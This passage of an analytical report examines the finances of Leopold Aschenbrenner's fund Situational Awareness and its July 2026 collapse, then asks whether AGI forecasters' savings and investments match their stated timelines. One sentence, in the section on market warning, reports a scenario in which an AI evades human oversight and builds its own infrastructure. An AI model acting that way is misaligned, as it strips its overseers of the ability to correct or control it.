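Situational Awareness's favourites included Bitcoin miners, which own sites with large connections to the electricity grid. Such connections are scarce, and some miners are turning their sites into AI data centres. Another favourite, Bloom Energy, makes fuel cells that generate power next to a data centre, so the owner doesn't have to wait years for a grid connection. The fund also invested in Nebius and CoreWeave, which rent out computing power.

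| End of | Value on Form 13F | What it included |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $4.14 billion | 54% shares and 46% options, with five puts and one call |
| December 2025 | Under $6.9 billion | Three calls and one put, on companies including Intel, Bloom Energy and the gas producer EQT |
| March 2026 | $13.68 billion | $8.46 billion of puts, bitcoin miners, and new stakes in SharonAI, T1 Energy and Hive Digital |
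| June 2026 | $20.24 billion | Sandisk ($5.67 billion), Micron ($5.57 billion), Bloom Energy, TSMC and Nebius |
| September 2026 | $1.58 billion | SharonAI shares ($441 million) and call options |

The 2025 figures come mostly from pages on two websites that track filings, 13Radar's *Situational Awareness* and InsiderSet's *Leopold Aschenbrenner*. At the end of September 2025, the ten largest positions made up 90% of the total, and the options covered Intel, Nvidia and a fund of gold-mining shares, among others. InsiderSet lists only one put at the end of December, but puts dominated the filing for the end of March 2026. Aschenbrenner's AGI forecast hardly changed over this period, so these swings presumably reflect his views on share prices.

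The June 2026 figures come from Freedom Bunker's *How Merciless The Market Is* (2026), a repost of an article from the financial blog ZeroHedge. Micron and Sandisk make memory chips. Memory companies made up more than half the fund's holdings by size, according to Asianet Newsable's *Situational Awareness Revives AI Portfolio After Summer Collapse*.

But the fund's November 2026 letter to investors says it was *short* Micron in July, according to Freedom Bunker. Much of the $5.57 billion may have been put options, which a summary could easily list as shares. In that case, more than a quarter of the June total was a bet against Micron, and memory companies made up much less of what the fund owned. The fund may instead have owned Micron shares in June and shorted the stock soon afterwards. The published summaries don't show which happened.

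The stake in Anthropic never appeared in these filings. Situational Awareness bought it in early 2025, and it was recently worth about $5 billion, according to *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent*, an article on a German share-tip site. Because Anthropic's shares now trade on the Nasdaq, the stake should appear in the filing for December 2026, unless the fund sells it first.

### What investors earned

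After fees, the fund gained 193% in 2025 and 439% in the first half of 2026. It then lost about 67% in July and 65% over the whole third quarter, which left it up 88.5% for the first nine months of 2026.

The German article is the only source for the 193%, but the figure fits what others reported. The Free Press' *How to Lose $35 Billion* cites a Wall Street Journal report from June 2026 that the fund was up 1,000% since it opened and 270% in the first five months of that year. Those gains multiply the original money by 11 and the end-of-2025 value by 3.7, and dividing the first by the second implies a gain of roughly 197% from November 2024 to the end of 2025.

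The same figures imply a gain of about 46% in June 2026 alone, because an initial $100 would have grown from $370 in May (up 270%) to $539 a month later (up 439%).

How an investor did depends mainly on when she invested. The table shows the value of $100 after fees.

| Invested $100 on | End of June 2026 | End of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2025 | $1,579 | $552 |
| 1 January 2026 | $539 | $189 |
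| 1 July 2026 | $100 | $35 |

An investor who joined in July needs a gain of 186% to get her money back. One who joined in January 2025 still has more than five times what she put in, down from sixteen times before the loss. IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* uses the same arithmetic for 2026 to explain how a fund could lose 65% in a quarter and still be far ahead for the year.

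The fund lost 67% in July and gained about 6% over the next two months, leaving it down 65% after three. On 24 July, six days before the forced sale, Aschenbrenner wrote to clients that 1 August was "a particularly good time to add funds". Money added that day would have missed the July loss and earned the 6%, although Freedom Bunker mocks the advice. The letter was much more misleading about the danger to the money clients already had in the fund.

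### Why a fall in prices forces a fund to sell

A fund that borrows to buy shares gives the lender some of them as security. When the shares lose value, the lender asks for more security or for part of its money back, which is known as a margin call. A fund that can't meet the call has to sell shares.

Suppose a fund has $100 of its own capital, borrows $300 and owns $400 of shares, so its leverage is four. The table shows what happens if prices fall by 10% and the lender requires the fund to return to its original leverage.

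| | Shares | Loan | Own capital | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $400 | $300 | $100 | 4 |
| After prices fall by 10% | $360 | $300 | $60 | 6 |
| After selling $120 of shares | $240 | $180 | $60 | 4 |

The 10% fall has cost the fund 40% of its capital. Its leverage has also risen from four to six, because the loan stays the same while the capital shrinks. To get back to four, it has to sell a third of its shares at the lower price. A 25% fall from the starting price would have cost it all its capital.

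The last row assumes that the fund can sell at the current price, which is realistic for a small investor. But a fund that sells billions of dollars of shares in a few companies pushes down the price of those shares. If its selling lowers prices by another 10%, it receives only $108 and still owes $192, while its remaining shares are worth $216. The fund sold a third of its shares to become safer, but it is now closer to ruin, with $24 of capital and a leverage of nine.

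Other traders can make this worse if they know that a fund must sell. They can short the same shares first, then buy them back at a lower price when the fund sells.

Short positions are supposed to limit a fund's losses when the market falls. Suppose a fund owns $160 of shares and is short $100 of others. If all the shares fall by 20%, it loses $32 on those it owns but gains $20 on the shorts, for a net loss of $12. This protection works only if both groups of shares move in the same direction. If the shares it owns fall by 30% while those it has shorted rise by 20%, it loses $48 on the first group and $20 on the second, or $68 in total.

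### July 2026

Both groups of shares moved against Situational Awareness. The Free Press reports that over about two weeks most of the AI shares Aschenbrenner favoured fell by more than 30%, while the software shares he had shorted rose by a similar amount. Investors had begun to doubt whether spending on AI infrastructure would pay off. Delo's *Nemški genij pri UI izgubil 30 milijard dolarjev*, which draws on a New Yorker interview with Aschenbrenner, adds that they feared the shortage of memory chips would turn into a glut.

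The fund's hedges were badly matched to what it owned. According to NDTV Profit's summary of the November letter in *Gold Is Dead, Nvidia Doomed, Buy The Mona Lisa*, Micron fell by about 30%, which made money for the fund, but SK Hynix and Kioxia, which the fund owned, fell by 55% to 65%. Freedom Bunker says the puts bought to protect against a crash covered the companies that fell least.

By 22 July the fund had lost 31% for the month before fees, and rumours about it were spreading in New York. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that competitors worked out what the fund owned and shorted those shares. They can't have relied on its filings alone, because its latest public filing at the time described its holdings in March. Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan then demanded more collateral. The fund sold shares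 to meet these demands, and prices fell further.

On Wednesday 29 July, Aschenbrenner tried to raise cash from his private holdings. 张 reports in *华尔街“AI股神”7月单月亏67%，清仓后致信道歉* that investors led by Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital agreed late that night to buy $3.5 billion of Anthropic shares from the fund, but that the fund withdrew on Thursday morning. Roytburg says only that the deal fell through. By then Aschenbrenner had probably found an alternative. He had been negotiating past midnight with the large hedge fund firms Citadel and Millennium, while the Collison brothers, who had backed him from the start, spent hours at his offices.

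Before the market opened on Thursday, Citadel bought about $16 billion of listed shares held by Situational Awareness, at more than 10% below market value. The discount alone cost the fund at least $1.6 billion. Aschenbrenner used the proceeds to repay his lenders.

Reports disagree on how much of the portfolio Citadel bought. AI World says Citadel bought all the publicly traded holdings, and most other accounts say the bulk of them. According to Freedom Bunker, the November letter says the fund closed all its short positions and sold half of its listed shares in the block. If so, it must have sold most of the other half separately, because by August private companies made up around 70% of what remained.

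The shares it sold rose by 20% or more on the same day, according to *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent*. They may well have risen because the forced selling was over, and Aschenbrenner couldn't have known that his lenders would give him until the evening, so the rise doesn't show that he should have waited another day. Citadel resold almost all of the shares within about three weeks, Freedom Bunker reports, and its main fund gained 6% in July.

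That Thursday night, Aschenbrenner told investors that the fund had lost 67% in July but was still up about 80% for the year. He said that he took full responsibility and that the fund would continue without bank loans. He married Balwit in Carmel, California, that weekend.

He also compared the episode to a bank run and partly blamed the traders who had shorted his holdings. The comparison fits his lenders, who all wanted their money at once, but not his clients, since Wallstreetcn reports that a lock-up prevented many early investors from withdrawing before September. Without the lock-up, Aschenbrenner might have had to sell the Anthropic stake as well.

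### How much had the fund borrowed?

Roytburg writes in the same sentence that the fund was "leveraged three to four times" and that it borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of capital, which would make its leverage four to five. *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* says the fund had about four dollars in shares for every dollar of capital. The November letter gives much lower figures for the start of July: shares worth 1.6 times the fund's capital and short positions equal to its capital, or 2.6 times in all.

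The letter's figures fit the size of the loss better. A fund with shares worth 1.6 times its capital and short positions equal to its capital loses 68% if its shares fall 30% and the assets it has shorted rise 20%, as in the earlier example. With shares worth four times its capital, it would have lost everything once they fell 25%.

The accounts may also describe different dates. Take a fund with $100 of capital, $160 of shares and $100 of short positions. If the shares fall to $140 and the short positions rise to $111, its capital falls to $69. That is a 31% loss, the same as Situational Awareness's by 22 July. The fund's positions then total $251, or about 3.6 times its capital. Bankers who looked at Situational Awareness in late July could therefore have seen leverage of three to four, even if Aschenbrenner started the month with 2.6 and never borrowed more. This assumes he hadn't yet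 sold much.

Cliff Asness, who runs the investment firm AQR, summed up the mistake for The Free Press in the phrase "You never go full Kelly". The article explains this as seeking the highest possible return with no regard for risk, which isn't quite right. The Kelly rule gives the leverage that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run, and it does take account of risk:

leverage = (expected yearly return − cost of borrowing) / (standard deviation of returns)²

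Someone whose γ is 1, as in this report's examples of the consumption rule, would choose exactly this amount. If AI shares have a standard deviation of 50% a year, owning 1.6 times her capital in them makes sense only if she expects them to beat the cost of borrowing by 40 percentage points a year. To own four times her capital, she would have to expect 100 points.

Aschenbrenner may have expected something like that, since his fund had just gained 439% in six months. But investors who overestimate returns borrow too much under the Kelly rule, and at twice the right leverage their wealth grows no faster in the long run than the interest rate on the loan. The rule also doesn't account for margin calls and sudden crashes, so even investors who like it usually borrow much less than it allows.

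### What was the $45 billion?

Most reports say the fund had $45 billion in assets at its peak, and several attribute that figure to CNBC. Roytburg calls it capital, which would mean the fund's own money after debts. *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* says it included loans and private stakes. Hedgeweek, citing the Financial Times, says only that the fund managed more than $20 billion before the crisis. The November letter puts the fund's value after debts at nearly ten times the roughly $4 billion it started the year with, or somewhat under $40 billion. Delo also gives about $40 billion, with more than $100 billion of total market exposure.

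The letter and Delo agree surprisingly well. Forty billion dollars of capital at 2.6 times leverage is $104 billion of positions. A 67% loss of that capital would have left about $13 billion, not far from the $10 billion most reports give for the end of July. If the $45 billion had included borrowed money, at four times leverage, the fund would have had only about $11 billion of its own, and under $4 billion after July.

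A 439% gain turns $4 billion into less than $22 billion, so the rest of the $40 billion must have come from new clients' money and the profits on it. According to the letter, about 90% of the growth was profit. That is possible only if roughly $3.5 billion arrived very early in the year, but filings show that the main fund had raised $1.76 billion in its whole history by March. Other investment vehicles may have raised the rest, or some of these figures may be imprecise. Most of the estimated $27 billion to $35 billion that clients lost in July was profit from the previous few months.

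### The SEC's questions

In August the SEC subpoenaed large Wall Street banks for information about the fund's trading, according to anonymous sources in *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness* (Parmar, Doherty and White, 2026). A subpoena is a legal demand for evidence. It doesn't mean that the SEC has found wrongdoing, or even that the fund is the focus of an investigation, and many SEC inquiries end without any action. The SEC declined to comment. The fund promised to cooperate and said regulators would naturally look closely at any prominent fund with large gains or losses.

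Delo goes further and says the SEC has opened an investigation into how the fund managed risk and communicated with its investors. Parmar and her colleagues mention only trading activity, though risk management and investor communications would be obvious subjects to investigate, particularly after the letter of 24 July.

### Did the fund collapse again in October?

Aschenbrenner was buying again within weeks. According to Freedom Bunker, a bank strategist noticed in early September that someone had spent about $315 million on call options that would pay off only if AI shares rose sharply by January, and the Financial Times later confirmed that the buyer was Situational Awareness.

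The filing for 30 September, which became public on 16 November, lists nine positions worth a total of $1.58 billion. Singh gives the details in *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks* and warns that that total isn't the size of the fund.

| Position | Type | Listed value |
|---|---|---|
| SharonAI | Shares | $440.7 million |
| Bloom Energy | Call options | $389.2 million |
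| Nebius | Call options | $332.6 million |
| Sandisk | Call options | $182.7 million |
| Roundhill Memory ETF | Call options | $140.3 million |
| CleanSpark, IREN, Bitdeer and Fermi | Shares | About $92 million in total |

SharonAI is an Australian company that rents out computing power, and the fund owned more than a fifth of its main class of shares.

Journalists misread this filing too. In *Nicht schon wieder*, Klotter (2026) took the fall from $20.24 billion to $1.58 billion to mean that the fund had lost 92% of its value in 2026. The fund was up 88.5% for the year on that date. It had sold most of the missing shares to Citadel and used the money to repay debts.

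Mint's *From Nvidia to gold, why this 25-year-old investor sees a $500 trillion* says the $315 million of options made up about two thirds of the listed holdings, but this confuses the price of the options with the value of the shares they cover. The four option positions are listed at $1.045 billion, which is two thirds of the total. If these are the options the fund bought for $315 million, it paid about 30 cents per dollar of listed value.

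AI shares fell sharply in October. SharonAI lost 58% that month and another 11% in the first half of November, IREN lost 41% and Nebius 35%. NDTV Profit's *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24* attributes the fall to worries about a slowdown in AI development, the debts of some AI companies and the result of the US midterm elections. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* notes that it isn't known whether the fund still owned any of the nine positions by then.

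The filing doesn't support Freedom Bunker's conclusion that Aschenbrenner "blew up again". An option can't be worth less than zero, so if the calls were still worth about $315 million at the end of September, they could lose no more than that afterward. The SharonAI shares would have fallen from $441 million to about $165 million. Even if the fund held everything and the options became worthless, it would have lost about $640 million, or roughly 6% of a $10 billion fund. It may have had larger losses on foreign shares or private companies, which the form doesn't cover. But without loans it couldn't face margin calls, so it could wait for prices to recover.

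### The November letter

In the letter to investors dated 24 November, Aschenbrenner says July's fall in AI shares was bound to hurt the fund badly, but that the fund "should never have been at risk". He blames how he built the portfolio, and writes that being too early is the same as being wrong. He estimates that a better-built fund would still have lost a little over half its value.

A loss of half would have left July's investors with $50 of each $100 instead of $33. So he attributes about three quarters of the loss to the market and his choice of shares, and only a quarter to what he now regards as his mistake. That split seems generous to him, because if the same kinds of shares fell 30% to 40%, a fund that owned them without loans or short positions would have lost only that much.

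Dina reports that for now the fund isn't borrowing, shorting shares or accepting new money. It is looking for a chief risk officer, a post it didn't have when it managed $40 billion. Its staff has grown from eight in June to about 30. Aschenbrenner expects to short shares again one day and perhaps to borrow, though less than before.

He had sounded much firmer in July, when he told investors he would no longer borrow from banks to enlarge his bets. Less than a week before the November letter, Hedgeweek reported that he was already talking to the bank Jefferies and the broker Clear Street about loans. Jefferies had once refused to work with the fund because of worries about the fund's hedging, and JPMorgan has stopped lending to it. One investor who had spoken to the fund's managers told the Financial Times that all they had learned was that risk management "needs a little more fine tuning".

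After Anthropic's listing in November, listed shares made up about 70% of the portfolio and private companies 30%, according to am730's *「AI股神」旗下基金據報第三季蝕65% 首9月回報率近九成*. In August the proportions were reversed. Freedom Bunker points out that much of the change came from Anthropic moving from the private group to the listed one when it went public. At around $5 billion, the Anthropic stake would be up to half of the fund. Aschenbrenner no longer has a loan that could ruin him, but he depends heavily on Anthropic, which also employs his wife.

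He expects Anthropic's annualized revenue to reach $1.2 trillion by the end of 2027, or $420 billion if governments restrict AI heavily. Hindustan Times calculates that $1.2 trillion would be 15 times the current rate. Stock analysts expect revenue of $130 billion for all of 2027. IBTimes UK notes that the two forecasts aren't directly comparable, since a fast-growing company ends the year at a much higher rate than its average. But no plausible growth pattern explains a gap that large, so either he or the analysts are badly wrong.

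Mint reports a bolder prediction, that Anthropic and OpenAI will together take in more than $1 trillion *during* 2027. Freedom Bunker and *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* both describe the $1 trillion as a yearly rate that the leading labs will reach by the end of 2027, which is more likely what he meant.

SharonAI's shares rose by more than 50% after the letter spread online in late November, Hindustan Times reports. If Situational Awareness still owned its fifth of the company, the letter raised the value of that stake by tens of millions of dollars. The fund's next Form 13F, due in mid-February 2027, will show whether it held the shares at the end of December.

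## How closely do the actions match the stated timelines?

Aschenbrenner published a date for AGI five months before his fund took its first outside money, so his actions are easy to compare with his forecast. Most other people are harder to check, because some gave a forecast years after they acted and many gave a probability of catastrophe instead of a date for AGI.

The table lists sixteen cases in which someone has forecast when AGI will arrive and done something that others can document. Each case uses the forecast made closest to the act. "Predicted" means the forecast is a good reason for the act, and the person would probably have acted differently if they expected AGI in 2060. "Either" means the act would make about as much sense if they expected AGI in 2060.

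| Person | Act | Closest forecast | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joshua Clymer | Left Columbia, 2022 | AI very likely to replace most jobs within two decades | Either |
| Dan Hendrycks | Paid nothing into his 401(k), 2023 | P(doom) over 80%, no date | Either |
| Sharon and Anton Korinek | Opened no college fund, 2023 | AI smarter than most humans by about 2033, judging by their children's ages | Predicted |
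| Daniel Kokotajlo | Resigned and risked his equity, 2024 | 70% chance of doom, no date | Either |
| Jeff Kaufman | Kept saving, 2024 | AI might seriously change society within two to five years | Either |
| Greg Colbourn | Took €10,000 for PauseAI and promised to repay double, 2024 | About a 50% chance of never having to repay at the end of 2027 | Predicted |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Started an AGI-thesis fund, 2024 | AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" | Either |
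| Alice Blair | Left MIT, by 2025 | Might die because of AGI before graduating in 2027 | Predicted |
| Jacob Coxon | Resigned two months before vesting, 2026 | AI could be out of control by the end of 2027 | Predicted |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science | Stayed in his job, 2026 | Over 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years | Either |
| Nate Soares | Doesn't save for retirement, 2026 | Over 50% chance of extinction within ten years | Predicted |
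| David Krueger | Does no retirement planning, 2026 | Over 50% chance of extinction, perhaps within five years | Predicted |
| Roman Yampolskiy | Pays in the maximum, 2026 | 99.9% chance of extinction within a century | Opposite |
| Adam Gleave | Saves more, 2026 | 5% chance of catastrophe within a few years, 15% over several decades | Either |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Keeps planning for retirement, 2026 | About 70% chance of catastrophe in his lifetime | Either |
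| Andreas Kirsch | Changed nothing, 2026 | Covid-scale catastrophe quite likely within five years without precautions | Either |

Nine of the sixteen acts fit either date, six are what we would expect from the forecast, and one is the opposite. Some of these judgements are debatable. Coxon might have resigned at once whatever his timeline if he thought the work was wrong, and Gleave's extra saving would count as expected if he had said when he expects AI to take people's jobs. Mowshowitz's case is unclear because nobody has reported how much he saves.

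### Forecasts of doom are not dates for AGI

Only four of the forecasts in the table, those of Clymer, the Korineks, Kaufman and Aschenbrenner, are about what AI will be able to do or how it will change society, and none of them includes a numerical probability. Aschenbrenner gave the clearest definition, AI that can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. The rest of the table's forecasts are about death, disaster or loss of control. Someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction within ten years may still be nearly certain that AGI will arrive by then.

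Hendrycks's forecast is particularly hard to date. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes him in 2023 as putting his P(doom) above 80%, without saying by when. In 2025 he expected AI to automate everything before he could draw on a retirement fund. That could be as late as about 2055, when he reaches 59½, the usual age for penalty-free withdrawals, since he was in his late 20s in 2023.

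The same page gives Kokotajlo's 70% estimate from 2023, which is the closest in time to his resignation. His scenario *AI 2027*, which The New York Times introduced as a forecast of "some kind of machine god" by 2027, is less suitable for this comparison because he published it a year after leaving OpenAI.

Coxon's best-known sentence, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), describes what "the people building AI" believe, so it isn't quite his own forecast either. He said himself that things *could* be out of control by the end of 2027, but he gave no probability.

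Soares's 2026 forecast can explain why he still doesn't save for retirement, but not why he stopped. IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* reports that he stopped paying into his Google 401(k) after he switched to full-time alignment research. Mint says he has worked on alignment for more than 12 years, so he may have stopped by 2014, simply because he changed jobs.

### The same risk, with opposite savings

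Soares and Yampolskiy are good cases for Denkenberger's savings rule, because their forecasts sound very different but imply almost the same yearly risk. Yampolskiy's forecast comes to about 6.7% a year if the risk is constant, and so does Soares's:

1 − 0.5^(1/10) ≈ 6.7%

Under the rule, people save in proportion to the chance that transformative AI won't have arrived when they retire. Neither man has published his savings or his retirement date, so the following numbers are assumptions. Each would otherwise save $10,000 a year and plans to retire in 25 years. The risk stays at 6.7% a year, and transformative AI arrives only by killing everyone. The chance that it hasn't arrived by retirement is then

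(1 − 0.067)^25 ≈ 18%

and each man should save $1,800 a year. Soares saves nothing for retirement, while Yampolskiy pays in as much as he can.

The result depends heavily on these assumptions. If all of Soares's risk fell within the next ten years and humanity was safe afterwards, he should save $5,000. If most of Yampolskiy's risk came after his retirement, he could save nearly the full amount, and the table should list him under "either". But transformative AI might arrive without killing anyone, which would lower both figures to less than $1,800.

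By this rule, Soares is only $1,800 a year away from the right amount and Yampolskiy may be off by $8,200. But Yampolskiy's mistake is safer, because if he is wrong to save, he has gone without some luxuries, whereas if Soares is wrong, he could be poor in old age.

### Tyler Cowen's challenge

Some economists think the behaviour of people who predict AGI soon shows that they don't mean what they say. Caplan points to how few of them borrow. Tyler Cowen, his colleague at George Mason University, points to how they invest, and made this argument on his blog in August 2026.

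In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen recommends that people who fear an AI catastrophe spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options that pay only if the market falls a long way. They can keep the rest of their money in shares and don't need to borrow. He expects most bad scenarios to include a period of alarm when markets fall and they could cash in the puts. Few if any of them buy puts, he writes, perhaps because deep down they think AI "really won't be that bad after all".

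Cowen doesn't accept owning Nvidia shares as evidence of belief, because someone who is completely wrong about AI can still earn a normal return on shares. A put usually loses money unless the buyer is right.

He was replying to the writer Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees some risk that it kills everyone. Chivers argued that betting against the market would lose money in the first case and be pointless in the second. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, Yglesias (2026) makes a similar point from experience. People worried about AI safety have mostly advised him to buy, including Nvidia shares and options that pay out if the whole market soars. He argues that, for an investor, the opposite of their view is that AI is a bubble. He also finds it a little embarrassing that their view is so hard to tell apart from optimism.

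The records of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner's fund, support Yglesias. In March 2026, the fund listed $8.46 billion of puts on AI chip companies, far more than anyone else in the table is known to have held, even though Aschenbrenner is among the table's most bullish people. Someone who thinks AI is a bubble would buy the same puts, so they are much weaker evidence of a person's beliefs than Cowen suggests.

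### How much warning would there be?

The value of the puts depends on whether markets fall while people can still collect. Suppose $5,000 of puts pays $100,000 in a year when AI causes a crash, and nothing otherwise. With Soares's 6.7% annual risk of extinction, if a crash always comes early enough for people to collect, the puts return $6,700 a year on average, more than they cost. If a crash comes early enough in only half of the cases, they return $3,350 on average and lose money. Crashes that aren't followed by extinction would raise both figures.

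In the catastrophe Soares describes to The Atlantic, the AI evades human oversight and builds its own infrastructure, so investors get little warning. Cowen answers this kind of objection in Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), arguing that if some people can already see the danger, others will notice too as cyberattacks and similar incidents multiply.

That is a reasonable expectation, but investors who notice a danger may not sell shares because of it. They might even buy, taking more cyberattacks as proof that AI is powerful. When AI shares fell in July 2026, reports attributed the fall to doubts about spending and a possible glut of memory chips. Coxon later told Axios that recent cyber incidents at the labs had made the danger evident.

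Cowen adds that someone who dies suddenly with unused puts has lost nothing if she bought them with savings she would never have spent. This is true if she would otherwise have left the money in an account, but not if she would have given it to a campaign against AI development.

### Do the believers' replies hold up?

People who expect AGI soon but still save most often cite uncertainty, which explains much of their saving. One commenter on the LessWrong post *You can't really bet on doom* argues that someone who thinks the universe has a 95% chance of vanishing should still plan for the other 5%. Yampolskiy says nearly the same about the 0.1% chance he gives humanity of surviving.

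Gleave has the most carefully balanced plan of the six people Business Insider interviewed. About half of his portfolio is in global index funds, according to Ημέρα, and he also owns CoreWeave, Nebius, Micron, SK Hynix and a fund of semiconductor companies. These shares may well rise if AI takes his job, and if AI disappoints, he expects to lose money on them but earn a salary for many more years. Uncertainty is a poor answer to Cowen's argument, though, because people buy insurance when they are unsure.

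Lack of credit can explain why someone who expects AGI soon hasn't borrowed money, but not why they haven't bought puts, which don't require a loan. Chow and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that people who thought markets were wrong about AI could borrow cheaply and spend the money on AI safety. Colbourn borrowed for a similar purpose, but at a high rate because banks wouldn't lend to him. His case supports the explanation that credit is hard to get, though a well-paid engineer at an AI lab could probably get a loan.

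Another reply is that money will be useless after AGI. This fits Soares, who expects extinction. It doesn't fit Aschenbrenner, who said capital would matter a great deal, or Gleave, who saves because he may lose his salary. People who expect money to become useless also have a reason to spend it or give it away now. The Korineks' expensive holiday is one of the few documented examples of such spending.

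The cases give more support to altruism. Krueger told Business Insider that he had left "enormous financial incentives" behind by turning down jobs at technology companies, according to a Greek-language report in Ημέρα. Coxon gave up his grant, and The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he was leaving the industry altogether. Yampolskiy has ruled out direct investments in labs that develop advanced AI. These people gave up money for their views, but most of it was income they never received, which an economist looking for trades would miss. But someone who wants to prevent a catastrophe could also use the winnings from a put, so altruism doesn't fully answer Cowen.

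Aschenbrenner's losses in July 2026 showed how expensive it can be to be right too early. He had borrowed money, which Cowen's proposal avoids, but the proposal requires steady spending instead. If Soares had spent $5,000 to $10,000 a year on puts since 2016, he would have paid $50,000 to $100,000 by now. He would have recovered some of it in the 2020 Covid crash, which had nothing to do with AI. Cowen thinks uncertainty about dates is no excuse if the evidence of danger is growing, but a buyer who keeps moving the date later pays the premium again every year.

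*You can't really bet on doom* offers a largely non-financial explanation, which is that society has a standard plan for a normal future (study, buy a house, save) but none for a strange one. People who want politicians to listen also have reason to look conventional. Soares and Krueger campaign in public and still talk openly about not saving or planning, but the wish to look conventional may well stop others from doing the same.

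The same post claims that even people with a fatal diagnosis change their spending surprisingly little, apart from medical costs, but it cites no studies. If the claim is right, unchanged spending is weak evidence that people doubt their own stated timelines, since most of these patients presumably believe their doctors.

The charge of inconsistency is therefore strongest against the fairly small group of people who think catastrophe is highly likely within a few years, expect markets to fall first, and have done nothing about it. Kirsch comes closest to fitting this description, since most people would survive the disaster he expects and could still use money afterwards. But he makes that forecast on the assumption that governments and companies take too few precautions, and Mint reports that he already invested conservatively.

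### What people did when their forecasts moved

People who change their minds are a better test of whether beliefs affect actions than people who don't, because we can compare their actions before and after the change, while their age, character and family stay much the same. Hendrycks's P(doom) rose from about 20% in 2021 to over 80% in 2023, the year he told Marketplace that he wasn't paying into his 401(k). If he had been paying in before his estimate rose, this would be good evidence that the change affected his saving, but Marketplace doesn't report whether he had.

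The anonymous Boston parent gave a much clearer account of changing his savings, family plans and working life after his timeline shortened. The EA Forum respondent whose timeline shortened by about 20 years mostly spent more freely. So two people from the same community responded very differently to a large change in forecast.

Kokotajlo has publicly changed his forecast repeatedly, from 2027 in his scenario to 2029 in September 2025, and again in 2026. He made his big financial decision before all of these forecasts. Since then his job has been to publish forecasts, which he would presumably keep doing whether his date moved earlier or later. We could learn more from his revisions if he also published how much he saves.

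None of these people describes starting to save again after a forecast moved later. This matters because people who stop saving often argue that they can resume if they turn out to be wrong.

### Why the news favours people who stop

Most of the six people Business Insider interviewed hadn't stopped saving. But the Dagens PS headline was about an expert who doesn't save because he thinks humanity will be extinct within ten years, and Mint and IBTimes UK each ran an article about Soares alone. At least six articles in three countries report that Soares doesn't save for retirement, so a reader who counted articles instead of people could easily think that half a dozen researchers had stopped saving.

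Summaries can also make people sound more certain and more numerous than they are. Tangermann's made Hendrycks sound more certain, and its headline referred to two people, Soares and Hendrycks, as "AI experts" in general.

A simple calculation shows how much selection can matter. Two of Business Insider's six, Soares and Krueger, don't save or don't plan, which is odds of 2 to 4, or 0.5. To correct for selection, divide these odds by the number of times likelier a reporter is to pick such a person:

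true odds = observed odds / selection ratio

If the reporter was five times as likely to choose someone who had stopped as someone who hadn't, the true share is about 9%, not 33%. Nobody knows the real ratio, and even if we did, an estimate based on six people would be very imprecise.

People's silence about their finances can also be misleading. *You can't really bet on doom* quotes the psychologist Paul Bloom, who met a computer scientist who gave a 99% chance of extinction in about ten years. Bloom asked whether he saved for retirement or for his children's education, and the man avoided the question. Bloom guessed that the man's views had no effect on how he lived. Bloom may have been right, but the man may instead have stopped saving and not wanted to tell a stranger.

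### A study that could settle it

The best data would be pension contribution records, because they show what people paid and when, including the people no reporter would call. Employers have these records. With their staff's consent, researchers could link them to a yearly survey that asks for:

- the chance that transformative AI will arrive before the person plans to retire, with the same definition every year
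- P(doom), and whether they expect wages to collapse or everyone to share the gains
- any change of job, pay or employer contribution since the last survey
- other savings, debts and large gifts

The question about jobs would identify people who, like Soares, stopped paying into an account because they left the company. Asking about other savings would show whether people like Hendrycks save just as much somewhere more accessible.

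The study also needs a comparison group of similar age and income who expect AGI much later, ideally at the same employers so that both groups have the same pension scheme. Suppose people whose timelines have shortened cut their contributions from 12% of pay to 8%, while the comparison group goes from 11% to 10%. Higher rents or a poor year for pay may have affected both groups, so the new timelines might explain only the difference between the two cuts, which is three percentage points.

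The sample wouldn't have to be huge. If individual changes in contributions have a standard deviation of eight percentage points, the number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 8² / 3² ≈ 112

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a three-point effect at the usual 5% significance level. The number of people who answered the LessWrong census halved in a year, so researchers should probably recruit about 225 per group. They should also describe the study as a general survey of work and money, because if the invitation mentioned AI and pensions, the people most eager to answer would be those who had already stopped saving.

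The same data would test Denkenberger's rule directly. Under that rule, someone whose chance of reaching retirement before transformative AI falls from 80% to 60% should cut her retirement contributions by a quarter. If people whose estimates fell that much cut their contributions by only 2%, that would be much stronger evidence for Cowen's suspicion than the absence of puts is, provided they hadn't also begun to fear for their wages.
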